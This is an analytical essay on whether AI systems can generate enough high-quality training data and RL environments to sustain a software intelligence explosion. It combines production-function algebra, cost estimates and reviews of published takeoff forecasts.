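# Whether automated AI research can remove data and environment bottlenecks

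## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI developers need computing power ("compute") to build large language models. They also need text for the models to learn from, practice tasks, simulated settings in which to attempt those tasks, and programs that check the results. People have supplied most of these other inputs so far, by publishing on the internet or by working for pay. Automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, would include producing them. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can produce enough of these inputs, of high enough quality, that only compute would limit the pace of progress. The answer matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate while hardware grows little.

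Suppose a developer has just acquired ten times the compute it had a year ago. Its model already solves nearly every practice task the developer has, so the extra compute can only go to more attempts at tasks the model no longer learns from. The developer needs harder tasks, and the question is whether its own AI can make them.

Existing collections do run out of useful problems in this way. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, pooled about 78,000 maths problems from public training sets and had gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model solved most of the problems on every attempt and 6.3% of them on none. Together these two groups made up roughly 88% of the collection, and because of how the training works, that model could learn nothing from them.

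### The training loop

Training begins with pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reports that the base model was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens in total. The developers next trained the model on worked examples, then used three rounds of reinforcement learning (RL), first for reasoning, then for work as an agent that uses tools over many steps, and finally for general behaviour.

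In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scored attempts at a task rather than by imitating text. Training adjusts the model's weights to make whatever scored well more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, describe the parts of this process. An RL environment consists of the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a code repository or a working copy of Airbnb's website. A task combines an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, with a way of scoring the result. The verifier is the program or model that does the scoring, such as a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or a second language model with a marking scheme. In the simplest case, which *ReSyn* (2026) sets out, the verifier returns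 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Coding tasks often use a finer scale. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by human experts. All three work for Surge AI, which sells such tasks. They compared the model's performance before and after training. One evaluation problem is to add a feature involving FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services, and it lists 20 requirements. This problem was not in the training set, but its tests can show how the training loop would treat it.

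The model receives the request and the repository. It reads files, edits code, runs whatever tests it chooses, and eventually stops. The verifier then runs two groups of tests. The first group has 137 tests, which the model never sees and which fail on the original code but pass once the feature works. The second group passes on the original code and checks that existing features still work. The score is the fraction of the first group that passes, or zero if any test in the second group fails. Before its RL training, the model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it passed 121 of the 137 tests and scored 0.88.

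On its own, 0.88 does not tell the software which way to move the weights. The training run therefore collects eight attempts at each task and compares them, giving each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (score − mean score of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight

Suppose six attempts misplace the functions and two get everything right. The mean is 0.91, so the two perfect attempts get +1.73 and the six flawed ones get −0.58. The update makes the choices in the perfect attempts more likely and those in the flawed attempts less likely, even though all eight came close. After training on the 1,700 tasks, the model passed all 137 tests.

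The formula also explains the wasted maths problems. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a task that the model solves with probability *q* produces such a group with probability *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸. Mehta and colleagues calculate this as 43% when *q* is 0.1 and 66% when *q* is 0.05, so the harder the task, the more often the compute produces no update. Partial credit helps because it can rank eight attempts that all failed. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before using a task. One suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%.

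Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. When Lu and colleagues swapped one model for another on a harder subset of their problems, 32.3% of the problems moved between the always-solved, sometimes-solved and never-solved groups. A set of tasks becomes less useful for training as the model improves, and whoever adds new tasks has to match them to the model's current ability. Automatically generated tasks can also be too easy or too hard. *ClawLoop* (2026) describes an agent that trains on tasks synthesised for it. Between a third and a half of those tasks gave no signal, because the agent solved them every time or never.

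### The single-input picture

Many forecasts of AI progress leave these details out. They use a single-input picture, in which they predict capability from effective compute alone and assume that developers can buy or make everything else with it. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define effective compute as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so a developer that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms on the same chips has doubled its effective compute.

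*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth from pretraining alone at more than tenfold a year. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models about four years apart, raw training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold. Methods also became three times as efficient each year, contributing another factor of about 80. The combined increase is about 800,000-fold, or closer to ten million-fold with improvements made after pretraining included.

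Forecasters have good reasons to like a single input. One is its track record. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recalls that some of its staff noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and that several of its future founders made the idea precise in 2019 with "scaling laws", which predict how performance improves as models and their training data grow. Those laws included data from the start, but while the internet still held plenty of unused text, forecasters could assume that data would keep up with compute. A single number is also easy to use in a larger model. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, converts investment into effective compute and effective compute into the share of work that AI can automate. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, used a framework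 of this type to forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Estimates of the efficiency multiplier don't separate better algorithms from better data. Researchers estimate it by measuring how much less training compute a later model needs to match an earlier one, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does, and both kinds of improvement reduce that amount. The estimates are also imprecise. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Davidson, whose own forecasts extend this trend, now considers it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of the measured gains (*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought, 2026). Anyone who extends the trend is assuming that whatever improved the data will continue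 to improve it.

A competing view is that compute and data are complements, so a shortage of one wastes the other. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) compare running expensive training on poor tasks to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments and stands to gain if developers agree, but the zero-advantage arithmetic above supports at least part of their argument.

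The two pictures are compatible if developers can turn compute into data. An input is endogenous if the process under study produces it. Compute-centric forecasts already contain feedback loops in which better AI automates more work, which attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research, which leads to better AI. If AI systems can write good training tasks, then those tasks are endogenous too. Our developer can divert some of its new compute to writing them, and effective compute remains a decent predictor of progress. How much this slows the developer depends on how much compute it must divert and whether that amount rises as the tasks get harder. If the tasks can come only from human experts or records of real work, the extra compute sits unused until people produce more of them.

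### Bootstrapping and distillation

Plenty of evidence shows that models can learn from machine-made data, but much of it bears only loosely on self-improvement because the data came from a stronger model. In *MEnvAgent* (2026), for example, a pipeline built 3,005 coding tasks from 942 public repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted them, and weaker models improved after training on 3,872 records of successful solutions. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from a better teacher, and it is routine in the industry. The AI news publication Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the major companies train their smaller, cheaper models on the output of their biggest ones.

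Distillation can bring a model closer to the level of a stronger teacher model. The developer with the best model in the world has no stronger model to use as a teacher, and a software intelligence explosion would consist of repeated improvements to the best model. It would therefore need bootstrapping, in which a model improves by training on data made by a model no stronger than itself.

Bootstrapping lets a model learn from its own output because a verifier adds new information by running tests or checking a proof. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in eight may be unable to identify the right attempt. The verifier picks it out, and the update makes that kind of attempt more common. Mathematics and programming came first because, as Transformer notes, checking an answer in those fields is easier than finding one. Developers can also automate part of the checking. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next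 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes automatically synthesising the unit tests that score the model's code.

Real pipelines mix the two processes, which makes their results harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then training a single model to imitate them. Any capability that did not exist before would have to come from the first stage, while the second combines the specialists' skills in one model.

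*MagicBeanStalk* falls between the two. Lu and colleagues found that most of the maths collection was useless to gpt-oss-120b, so they had strong "teacher" models break the hard problems into parts and build new ones of suitable difficulty. Training on these raised the model's average over eight maths benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8, while training on the whole original collection raised it by only 1.1 points. The model learned from its own attempts, as in bootstrapping, but stronger models wrote the problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that well-targeted synthetic tasks are useful, but weak evidence that a frontier model could write them for itself.

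### Kinds of shortage, and when they could bite

A developer can lack data in quantity, quality or coverage, a division that Forethought's essay uses and Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley. Data quantity means more of a kind the developer already holds, such as further coding environments at the same level of difficulty. Data quality means data that shows the same skills done better, such as expert step-by-step solutions, harder environments, or the old collection with the bad examples filtered out. Data coverage means skills and knowledge the collection lacks altogether, such as instructions for operating factory machines. If the developer had only finished spreadsheets, a record of someone building a financial model in Excel would also add coverage.

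The developer with ten times the compute is short of quality in this sense, so a million more AI-written tasks at the old level wouldn't help much. Coverage is a different problem because a model may have to get information from the world about work it has never seen anyone do, no matter how much compute it spends thinking.

When the shortage arrives also matters. Davidson expects progress in three phases. In the first, developers continue to scale up today's methods until AI matches humans at AI research. Davidson counts AI as matching humans when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. A shortage in this phase would delay the start of any explosion. The shortage could easily be in what the data covers, because developers have abundant code to train on but far less data that records research taste, the sense of which experiments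 are worth running.

The second phase is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems inside a data centre do the research and eventually need to learn techniques that no human has written about. A shortage of data or environments in this phase would slow the acceleration or prevent it. The third phase is deployment across the economy, when AI has to learn thousands of particular jobs. A shortage then could leave a company with AI systems that are extraordinary researchers but cannot do much of the work elsewhere in the economy. The same evidence can therefore matter a lot for one phase and very little for another. For instance, success with machine-written coding tasks is stronger evidence that AI research can be automated than that a factory can.

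Davidson thinks data shortages will slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but will not stop it from accelerating, or stop AI from quickly learning most other work afterwards. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that much of the data needed to master AI research does not exist yet, and that producing it and learning to use it would lengthen the takeoff by several years.

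## A model of when data production counts as compute

A forecast based on compute alone can safely leave data out if developers can turn compute into data at a steady rate. Simple algebra shows why, and how much progress slows when people have to supply part of the work. The exponents are illustrative, not measured.

### Compute as the only input

Let Q stand for the capability of an AI system, T for the compute a developer spends on training, and D for the amount of useful data:

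Q = T^a · D^b

The exponents *a* and *b* determine how strongly capability responds to each input. If both are 0.5, ten times the training compute on the same data multiplies Q by about 3.2, and ten times as much of both multiplies it by ten. In this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, more of one input can make up for less of the other, though with diminishing returns. D counts only useful data, so a maths problem that the system already solves on every attempt adds nothing to it.

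Now suppose the developer makes its data with compute:

D = e · G

G is the compute spent on generating data, and *e* is the yield, meaning the useful data that each unit of compute produces. The developer has a total budget C to divide between T and G. It does best when moving a little compute from one to the other would no longer help, which happens when training gets a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) and data gets *b*/(*a* + *b*). Putting those shares back into the first formula gives

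Q ∝ e^b · C^(a+b)

Data is no longer a separate input, so only compute remains. With both exponents at 0.5, the developer spends half its budget on data, and increasing the budget tenfold raises Q tenfold.

The yield acts like software efficiency. Doubling *e* raises Q by a factor of 1.41, as would using 1.41 times the compute. In a footnote to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) similarly suggest treating synthetic data generation as a technique for increasing effective training compute.

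This result doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas form. Erdil and colleagues, who compared poor training tasks to cheap tyres on a Ferrari, think that compute and data are complements. The result still holds in that case if compute can produce the data, because the developer can split its compute between training and data production in the right proportion. Ten times as much total compute then provides ten times as much training compute and ten times as much data.

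This depends on the yield, *e*, not falling. As an AI system improves, tasks it can still learn from may take more compute to make. If *e* falls in proportion to Q, compute still predicts progress, but Q grows only as C^(2/3), so ten times the compute raises it 4.6-fold.

The formula also shows how extra compute can be miscounted as software progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better filtering of training data counts as a software gain that raises effective compute, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to make data. Suppose a developer keeps T fixed and increases G tenfold. Q rises 3.2-fold, and a rival with the old data would need ten times the training compute to match the developer's results. An observer would therefore record a tenfold gain in software efficiency, even though the gain came from using more compute. During a software intelligence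 explosion, total compute barely grows, so developers could not keep making gains this way.

### Adding human experts

Making data usually takes people as well. They write tasks, decide what a good answer looks like and catch mistakes. Let H be the expert time available and *h* its weight:

D = e · G^(1−h) · H^h

If *h* is 0.4 and H stays fixed, the exponent on the compute budget falls from 1 to 0.8. Ten times the compute then raises Q 6.3-fold, compared with tenfold when no human input is needed and 3.2-fold when the data is fixed. To get the full tenfold gain, the developer needs either 18 times the compute or ten times the compute and ten times the expert time. Hiring enough experts to double H, without adding compute, raises Q by only 15%. If compute grows at a constant rate and H stays fixed, an advance that would take eight years with no human input needed takes ten.

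Under this formula, a shortage of experts slows progress but never caps it, because enough compute can always make up the difference. That seems to overstate what compute can do for some kinds of data. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several frontier AI companies, including some for training models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads). He told Transformer that writing those tasks takes skilled red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and that top ones are scarce. Going too fast, he said, would "just produce slop". McIntyre has an interest in the claim because his company sells this expertise, but it is plausible, since a thousand extra drafts of an attack could be worth little if nobody competent has time to review them.

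In a case like that, human and machine inputs are complements, and a harmonic mean describes them better:

D = 2 / (1/M + 1/H)

M is the machine input, *e* · G in the earlier formula. With H fixed at 1, D is 1 when M is 1, 1.82 when M is 10, and 1.98 when M is 100. No amount of machine input raises D above 2. Once D is near that ceiling, extra compute helps only through training, so Q again rises about 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. A better yield doesn't help, because it only raises M.

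A developer might not be able to tell which formula applies while the mix of inputs is close to today's. When M and H are equal, a 1% increase in M raises D by 0.5% under both the harmonic mean and Cobb-Douglas with equal weights. When M is ten times H, the same increase raises D by only 0.09% under the harmonic mean, but still by 0.5% under Cobb-Douglas. Replacing a little human work with compute is therefore weak evidence that compute can replace much more of it.

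Both formulas belong to one family, in which a number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other:

D = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Forecasters have already had to choose values of ρ for other pairs of inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Thomas Kwa at that AI evaluation organisation, gives the values in the AI Futures Model, a detailed forecast of AI progress. Its median is −0.15 for labour and compute in AI research, and about −2 for one research task and another. Those numbers say nothing directly about data, but borrowing them shows how much depends on the choice. With H fixed at 1:

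| Value of ρ | D when M = 10 | D when M = 100 | Highest possible D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | about 100 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Kwa uses Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute, partly because their ratio changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast period, so the exact form has little effect on the results. The table supports that reasoning when ρ is −0.15. The reasoning would fail for data if ρ were −1, because a hundredfold increase in machine input would yield only a fifth of the data that Cobb-Douglas predicts.

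So far only people could supply H. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the experts' work, the experts need to do only the rest, so the same people can get 1/(1 − *f*) times as much done. METR's model treats research labour this way. With the harmonic mean, automating 90% of expert work raises the ceiling on D from 2 to 20, and automating 99% raises it to 200.

If AI can do all of the expert work, the ceiling disappears, because compute is again the only input. The developer divides it among training, generation and AI expert work. This holds even if the expert work takes a lot of compute. Suppose a unit of it takes a hundred times as much compute as a unit of generation. The developer then gets about a thirtieth of the data it would get if the two took the same amount, and Q is 5.5 times lower at every budget, but ten times the compute still raises Q tenfold.

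### What a synthetic token costs

The compute needed to generate one token gives a rough idea of how much data a given amount of compute can yield. A model with N parameters, or weights, needs about 2N arithmetic operations to generate a token, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, uses this figure but counts only active parameters, because current frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, three times as many as generating it. Processing the token takes 2N, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N.

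Developers discard much of what their models generate, though. If a developer keeps one sample in three, it generates three tokens for every one it uses, so generation takes 6N compute per token used, the same as training.

The same slides cite a 2022 rule of thumb that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. Training that model takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Having a model of the same size write 4.2 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps a third, takes about as many again. If both models are ten times larger, training and data production grow by the same factor, so data production still takes half of the combined compute. This matches the constant shares in the algebra above, as long as the developer can still keep a third of the tokens.

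The arithmetic is similar for reinforcement learning. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, it learns from only about a third of its groups of eight attempts. Generating the attempts therefore takes about as much compute per useful token as training does, even before counting anything else the developer has to run.

Checking samples also takes compute. Running a suite of software tests doesn't require a language model, but many tasks need one as the verifier. If the verifier is as large as the generator, processing a candidate takes another 2N FLOP per token. If the verifier also generates reasoning as long as the candidate, that adds another 2N per candidate token. The developer spends this compute on the samples it discards as well as those it keeps.

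| Procedure | Operations per token kept | Compared with training | Data's share of combined compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything, no model as verifier | 2N | 0.33 times | 25% |
| Keep one in three, no model as verifier | 6N | 1 time | 50% |
| Keep one in three, verifier reads each sample | 12N | 2 times | 67% |
| Keep one in three, verifier reads and reasons | 18N | 3 times | 75% |
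| Keep one in sixteen, no model as verifier | 32N | 5.3 times | 84% |

Counting operations probably understates the chip time needed to produce data, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of the time generating attempts, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in an appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation spent on generation uses two to five times as much chip time as one spent on pretraining. But a developer can train on the same generated tokens several times or reuse them for several models, which spreads the chip time spent generating them over more training.

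This leaves out the resources needed to invent the pipeline and to run the experiments that show whether the resulting data is any good. A language model may also learn less from a synthetic token that passes every check than from one in a good textbook, in which case *e* is lower than the operation count implies.

### How much compute goes into making data

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so public figures for data's share are mostly guesses. Transformer mentions guesses of around 20% without naming a source. The closest published match is AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. It estimates that synthetic data took 20% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. For a leading company, it projects that the share stays at 20% through 2026 and ranges between 22% and 27% during 2027. The forecast calls these numbers a "best guess" and says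 that other sections are better informed.

The 20% is a share of all OpenAI's compute, including the third that the forecast assigns to serving customers. Synthetic data would take about 31% of the compute used for research and training, which excludes that third and a small amount for monitoring. If OpenAI spent $5.4 billion on compute that year, as the forecast estimates, synthetic data would have cost it roughly $1.1 billion.

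The one-in-sixteen row in the table comes from the forecast's assumption that OpenAI had GPT-4o, its main model at the time, generate 500 trillion tokens and kept about 30 trillion after searching and grading. In the same scenario, a larger unreleased model supplied another 5 trillion tokens that needed no filtering.

Denain and Wu's spending estimates are better grounded but less specific. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of its roughly $5 billion research and development compute spending in 2024. The equivalent figures were 12.3% at Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5, and 22.6% at another Chinese developer, MiniMax, for periods running into 2025. The remainder includes synthetic data, experiments, basic research and unreleased models, and the estimates don't separate these uses. Synthetic data could therefore have taken up to about 90%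 of OpenAI's research and development compute spending.

These estimates cast doubt on the 20% guess. In the breakdown from AI 2027, training runs take about 62% of the compute used for research and training, and experiments take 6%. That is hard to reconcile with a figure of 9.6% for final runs, unless most of OpenAI's training in 2024 went into models that it released much later or not at all. If the forecast was that far off on training and experiments, its number for data deserves little confidence.

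MiniMax's figures are a poor guide to the frontier for a different reason. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, so some of its data was generated on another company's chips. The leading developer can't save compute that way.

The share of compute used for data production also depends on what counts as data production. AI 2027 counts reinforcement learning as training, although much of the work consists of a model generating attempts. In its 2024 breakdown, post-training takes 16% of total compute. Counting all of that as data production would raise the share from 20% to 36%.

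Some researchers think developers should spend far more compute on data. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* recommends using that 80% to select good text, rewrite existing text and generate new text.

The right share of compute to spend on data matters because, in the compute-only formula, it indicates the relative size of *a* and *b*. If developers divide their budgets well, spending 20% on data and 40% on training implies that *b* is half of *a*. With the exponents still summing to 1, ten times the compute would then raise Q 4.6-fold if data stayed fixed. If the right share is 80%, *b* is four times *a*, and the same increase would raise Q only 1.6-fold. The larger the share of compute that should go to making data, the less developers gain from extra compute when they can't make more data.

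### How published takeoff models treat data

Models of AI takeoff generally have no separate term for the cost of data or for the expert time needed to make it. Some omit data, and others include it in software, where it improves along with the rest of the software.

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 belongs to the first group, going by the outline in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Davidson splits AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. Automation and experiments produce better software, which raises effective compute. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. The model does not account for data separately. In the 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson acknowledges that if improving data quality becomes much harder once a software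 intelligence explosion begins, forecasts of such an explosion, including Davidson's own, have been too aggressive.

Epoch AI's *GATE* models delays in building up capital, limits on energy, and even the environmental heating that very large amounts of computation would cause. But it lists among its significant limitations that its account of AI development "abstracts away from important non-compute inputs like data availability and quality". *Announcing GATE* also states the assumption that any task eventually becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation. This assumption rules out the harmonic-mean case, because it means no task can permanently lack the data it needs.

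Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters and two inputs, human labour L and compute C. Research output is

R = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ

where *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. The median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development during 2032. Kwa found that shifting weight between labour and compute barely changes that date, because both are growing quickly. A third input that stayed fixed would have a much larger effect, as the fall from tenfold to 6.3-fold shows. Kwa does allow for progress hitting a wall, and one part of that scenario is laboratories finding nothing new on which they can usefully spend their resources. A shortage of useful training tasks would be one way to get there.

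Davidson and Houlden treat data differently in their 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion. They hold compute constant and count every other source of AI progress, including data, as software. AI researchers then improve software as a whole. In 56% of runs of the main simulation, at least three years of progress at recent rates happen within one year, and in 17%, at least ten years do. One variant accounts for the time needed to retrain models, which barely changes the results, and another has AI's contribution to research build up gradually. Neither makes data a separate constraint.

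A reader challenged them on this point, arguing that much recent progress came from having enough compute to exploit text that already existed, and that additional AI researchers couldn't discover a second internet. One of the model's authors agreed, calling the lack of careful thinking about data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking on the intelligence explosion. AI systems would have to find untapped sources, build virtual environments and write their own demonstrations, and would probably have nothing as easy to use as the internet. But the author argued that internet text is badly targeted at the skills that matter most, so abundant AI labour might produce much better data for teaching them. In terms of the algebra, this defence depends on *e* rising a long way and on AI being able to do the work in H. The reader replied that this gap in the model's treatment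 of data significantly limited how much the model could change their mind.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the team behind AI 2027, goes one step further by stating how its model treats data. The model implicitly assumes that any progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, notes that data could in practice be more or less of a bottleneck than this, and guesses that modelling it would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Lifland therefore adjusts the forecast by hand, and in December 2025 moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model. Lifland doesn't say how much of the delay is due to data.

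*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) keeps the same assumption but changes much else. The team now estimates when AI can replace a company's programmers mostly from how much AI speeds up those programmers today, with revenue and the length of coding tasks as alternatives. The model also now simulates the training run that a developer needs before it can benefit from a software improvement. Earlier versions omitted that step, and including it made takeoff somewhat slower. The team warns that it may have missed other such steps.

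They are also less comfortable with effective compute than before. In the update, they call the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", and the model's website now shows a capability index by default. The underlying equations have changed less than the display, since each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds a constant number of points to the index.

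## Arguments about data limits on AI research itself

Davidson expects data shortages to slow a software intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. Each stage would take longer than it would without the shortages, but still less time than the stage before. Progress might stop accelerating if the shortages got worse from stage to stage. In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, he writes that he would be surprised if data limits made the explosion take more than twice as long.

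Davidson concedes that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer only partly to other tasks. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens and build environments for most parts of an AI researcher's job.

### Software progress without more data

Training data has grown exponentially as AI has improved, and that growth can't continue. Davidson argues that a software intelligence explosion doesn't require it. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Finding those savings has taken more and more experiments, but researchers can use the same data in each one. A developer whose compute barely grows also couldn't keep multiplying its training data, even if more were available.

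This deals with the quantity of data but not its quality. Davidson thinks it plausible that better data explains much of the measured efficiency gains. If so, an explosion that continues the trend needs data quality to keep rising.

### The human-quality ceiling

So far, people have supplied most of that quality. Developers filter out bad text, pay experts for demonstrations, and build environments in which a model has to reproduce software that people have already written. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and human-made artefacts. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration of how to design an experiment is below the ceiling, and a demonstration by a future superintelligent system would be above it. Davidson admits that the concept is vague. Someone can always improve an expert's demonstration a little, and it's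 unclear how much they can improve it before the data no longer counts as coming from people.

Above the ceiling, filtering no longer helps because there is nothing better to find. An AI system would have to think about a problem for a long time, write a better solution than any it had trained on, and use that solution to train its successor. It would also have to build environments that teach models to write better software than any that exists. All this uses scarce compute, so Davidson expects progress to slow when developers pass the ceiling.

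He doesn't expect it to stop, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it. Experts can already build environments for tasks they couldn't do themselves. If a model learns to do such a task, its solutions are better than those experts could produce.

### The paradigm tax

Models could lack training data on important techniques once AI systems start inventing them. Today's models learned about the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and code repositories, as well as the paper that introduced it. A technique an AI system has just invented has no such literature, so models will understand it less well. Davidson calls this loss of ability a paradigm tax.

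The argument assumes that AI will still need far more examples than a person when it first matches humans at research. Davidson notes that language models currently learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. AI systems could make up for this by being faster, more numerous and better read. But they would then rely on a huge amount of human writing about existing methods, and might again do worse than human researchers when working with methods the AI systems had invented.

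If a model needs thousands of varied examples to learn a new technique, adding one paper about it to the next training set wouldn't help much. AI systems could write the examples, or developers could find ways for models to learn from fewer of them. Either would take work that today's developers don't have to do. A developer could avoid this work by ignoring new techniques, but would then miss promising ideas.

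The need to learn each new technique may not hold AI back for long. In a footnote, Forethought credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that people have to learn new techniques too, and that nobody has ten years' experience with something brand new. Once AI learns efficiently enough, it could read everything about a technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once, which no human researcher can do.

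### Whether the handicap stays constant

Davidson mainly argues that these problems slow every step by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With data limits, the two steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both take 50% longer, so the second is still a quarter as long as the first.

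Over a longer series of steps, the effect of data limits depends heavily on whether the handicap stays constant. Suppose that without data limits the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes three quarters as long as the one before (12, 9, 6.75 and so on). Even an endless series of these steps takes only 48 months. A constant 50% handicap makes every step take 1.5 times as long, which raises the total to 72 months, but the steps still shorten.

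If the multiplier itself grows 1.4-fold with each step, from 1.5 to 2.1 and then 2.9, each step takes 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 times as long as the last, so progress slows.

| Handicap multiplier | Each step relative to the last | First four steps, in months | All steps together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 48 months |
| Constant at 1.5 | 0.75 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 72 months |
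| Starts at 1.5, grows 1.08-fold per step | 0.81 | 18, 14.6, 11.8, 9.6 | 95 months |
| Starts at 1.5, grows 1.2-fold per step | 0.90 | 18, 16.2, 14.6, 13.1 | 180 months |
| Starts at 1.5, grows 1.4-fold per step | 1.05 | 18, 18.9, 19.8, 20.8 | No limit |

In this example, progress keeps accelerating as long as the multiplier grows less than 1.33-fold per step. Davidson's estimate that data limits won't double the length of the explosion requires slower growth, because about 8% per step is enough to double it. If the underlying acceleration is steeper, the multiplier can grow more before progress stops accelerating. In Davidson's four-month and one-month example, the multiplier would have to rise from 1.5 to 6 before the second step took as long as the first.

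Davidson expects a constant handicap because no step above the ceiling can draw on better human data, so its absence shouldn't hurt later steps more than earlier ones. That seems right about the missing human data, but AI systems have to make the replacement from scratch, and this could get harder faster than they get better at it. The handicap would then grow, which would appear as a falling yield in the production model above.

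Human writing also goes out of date gradually. The first techniques that AI invents may be variations on the transformer, for which existing textbooks still help, while later ones may have little in common with anything people have written about. The handicap could then grow for a few steps and level off once the old literature was useless. If the multiplier in the example grew 1.4-fold for three steps and then stayed constant, the steps would lengthen slightly before they began to shorten, and the whole explosion would take about 140 months, almost three times as long as without data limits.

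There are also reasons to expect the handicap to shrink. If developers find learning methods that let AI master ideas absent from human writing, the paradigm tax would apply only once. Davidson also considers a model in which data quality becomes steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. The historical trend would already include that slowdown, which would stop getting worse above the ceiling, so progress would accelerate more than the trend implies.

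Davidson leans against this last model, because constructing data seems different in kind from extracting data that already exists. He also notes that developers have been getting close to the ceiling in many areas, and that if software progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But if the difficulty begins only at the ceiling, as that difference suggests, smooth progress below it is weak evidence about what happens above. Davidson has no measurements of how the handicap changes from step to step, so the claim that it stays constant is an assumption.

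The calculation also assumes that the steps would shorten if data were plentiful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that they would, because the feedback from AI improving AI software is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. Forecasters summarise this with a parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

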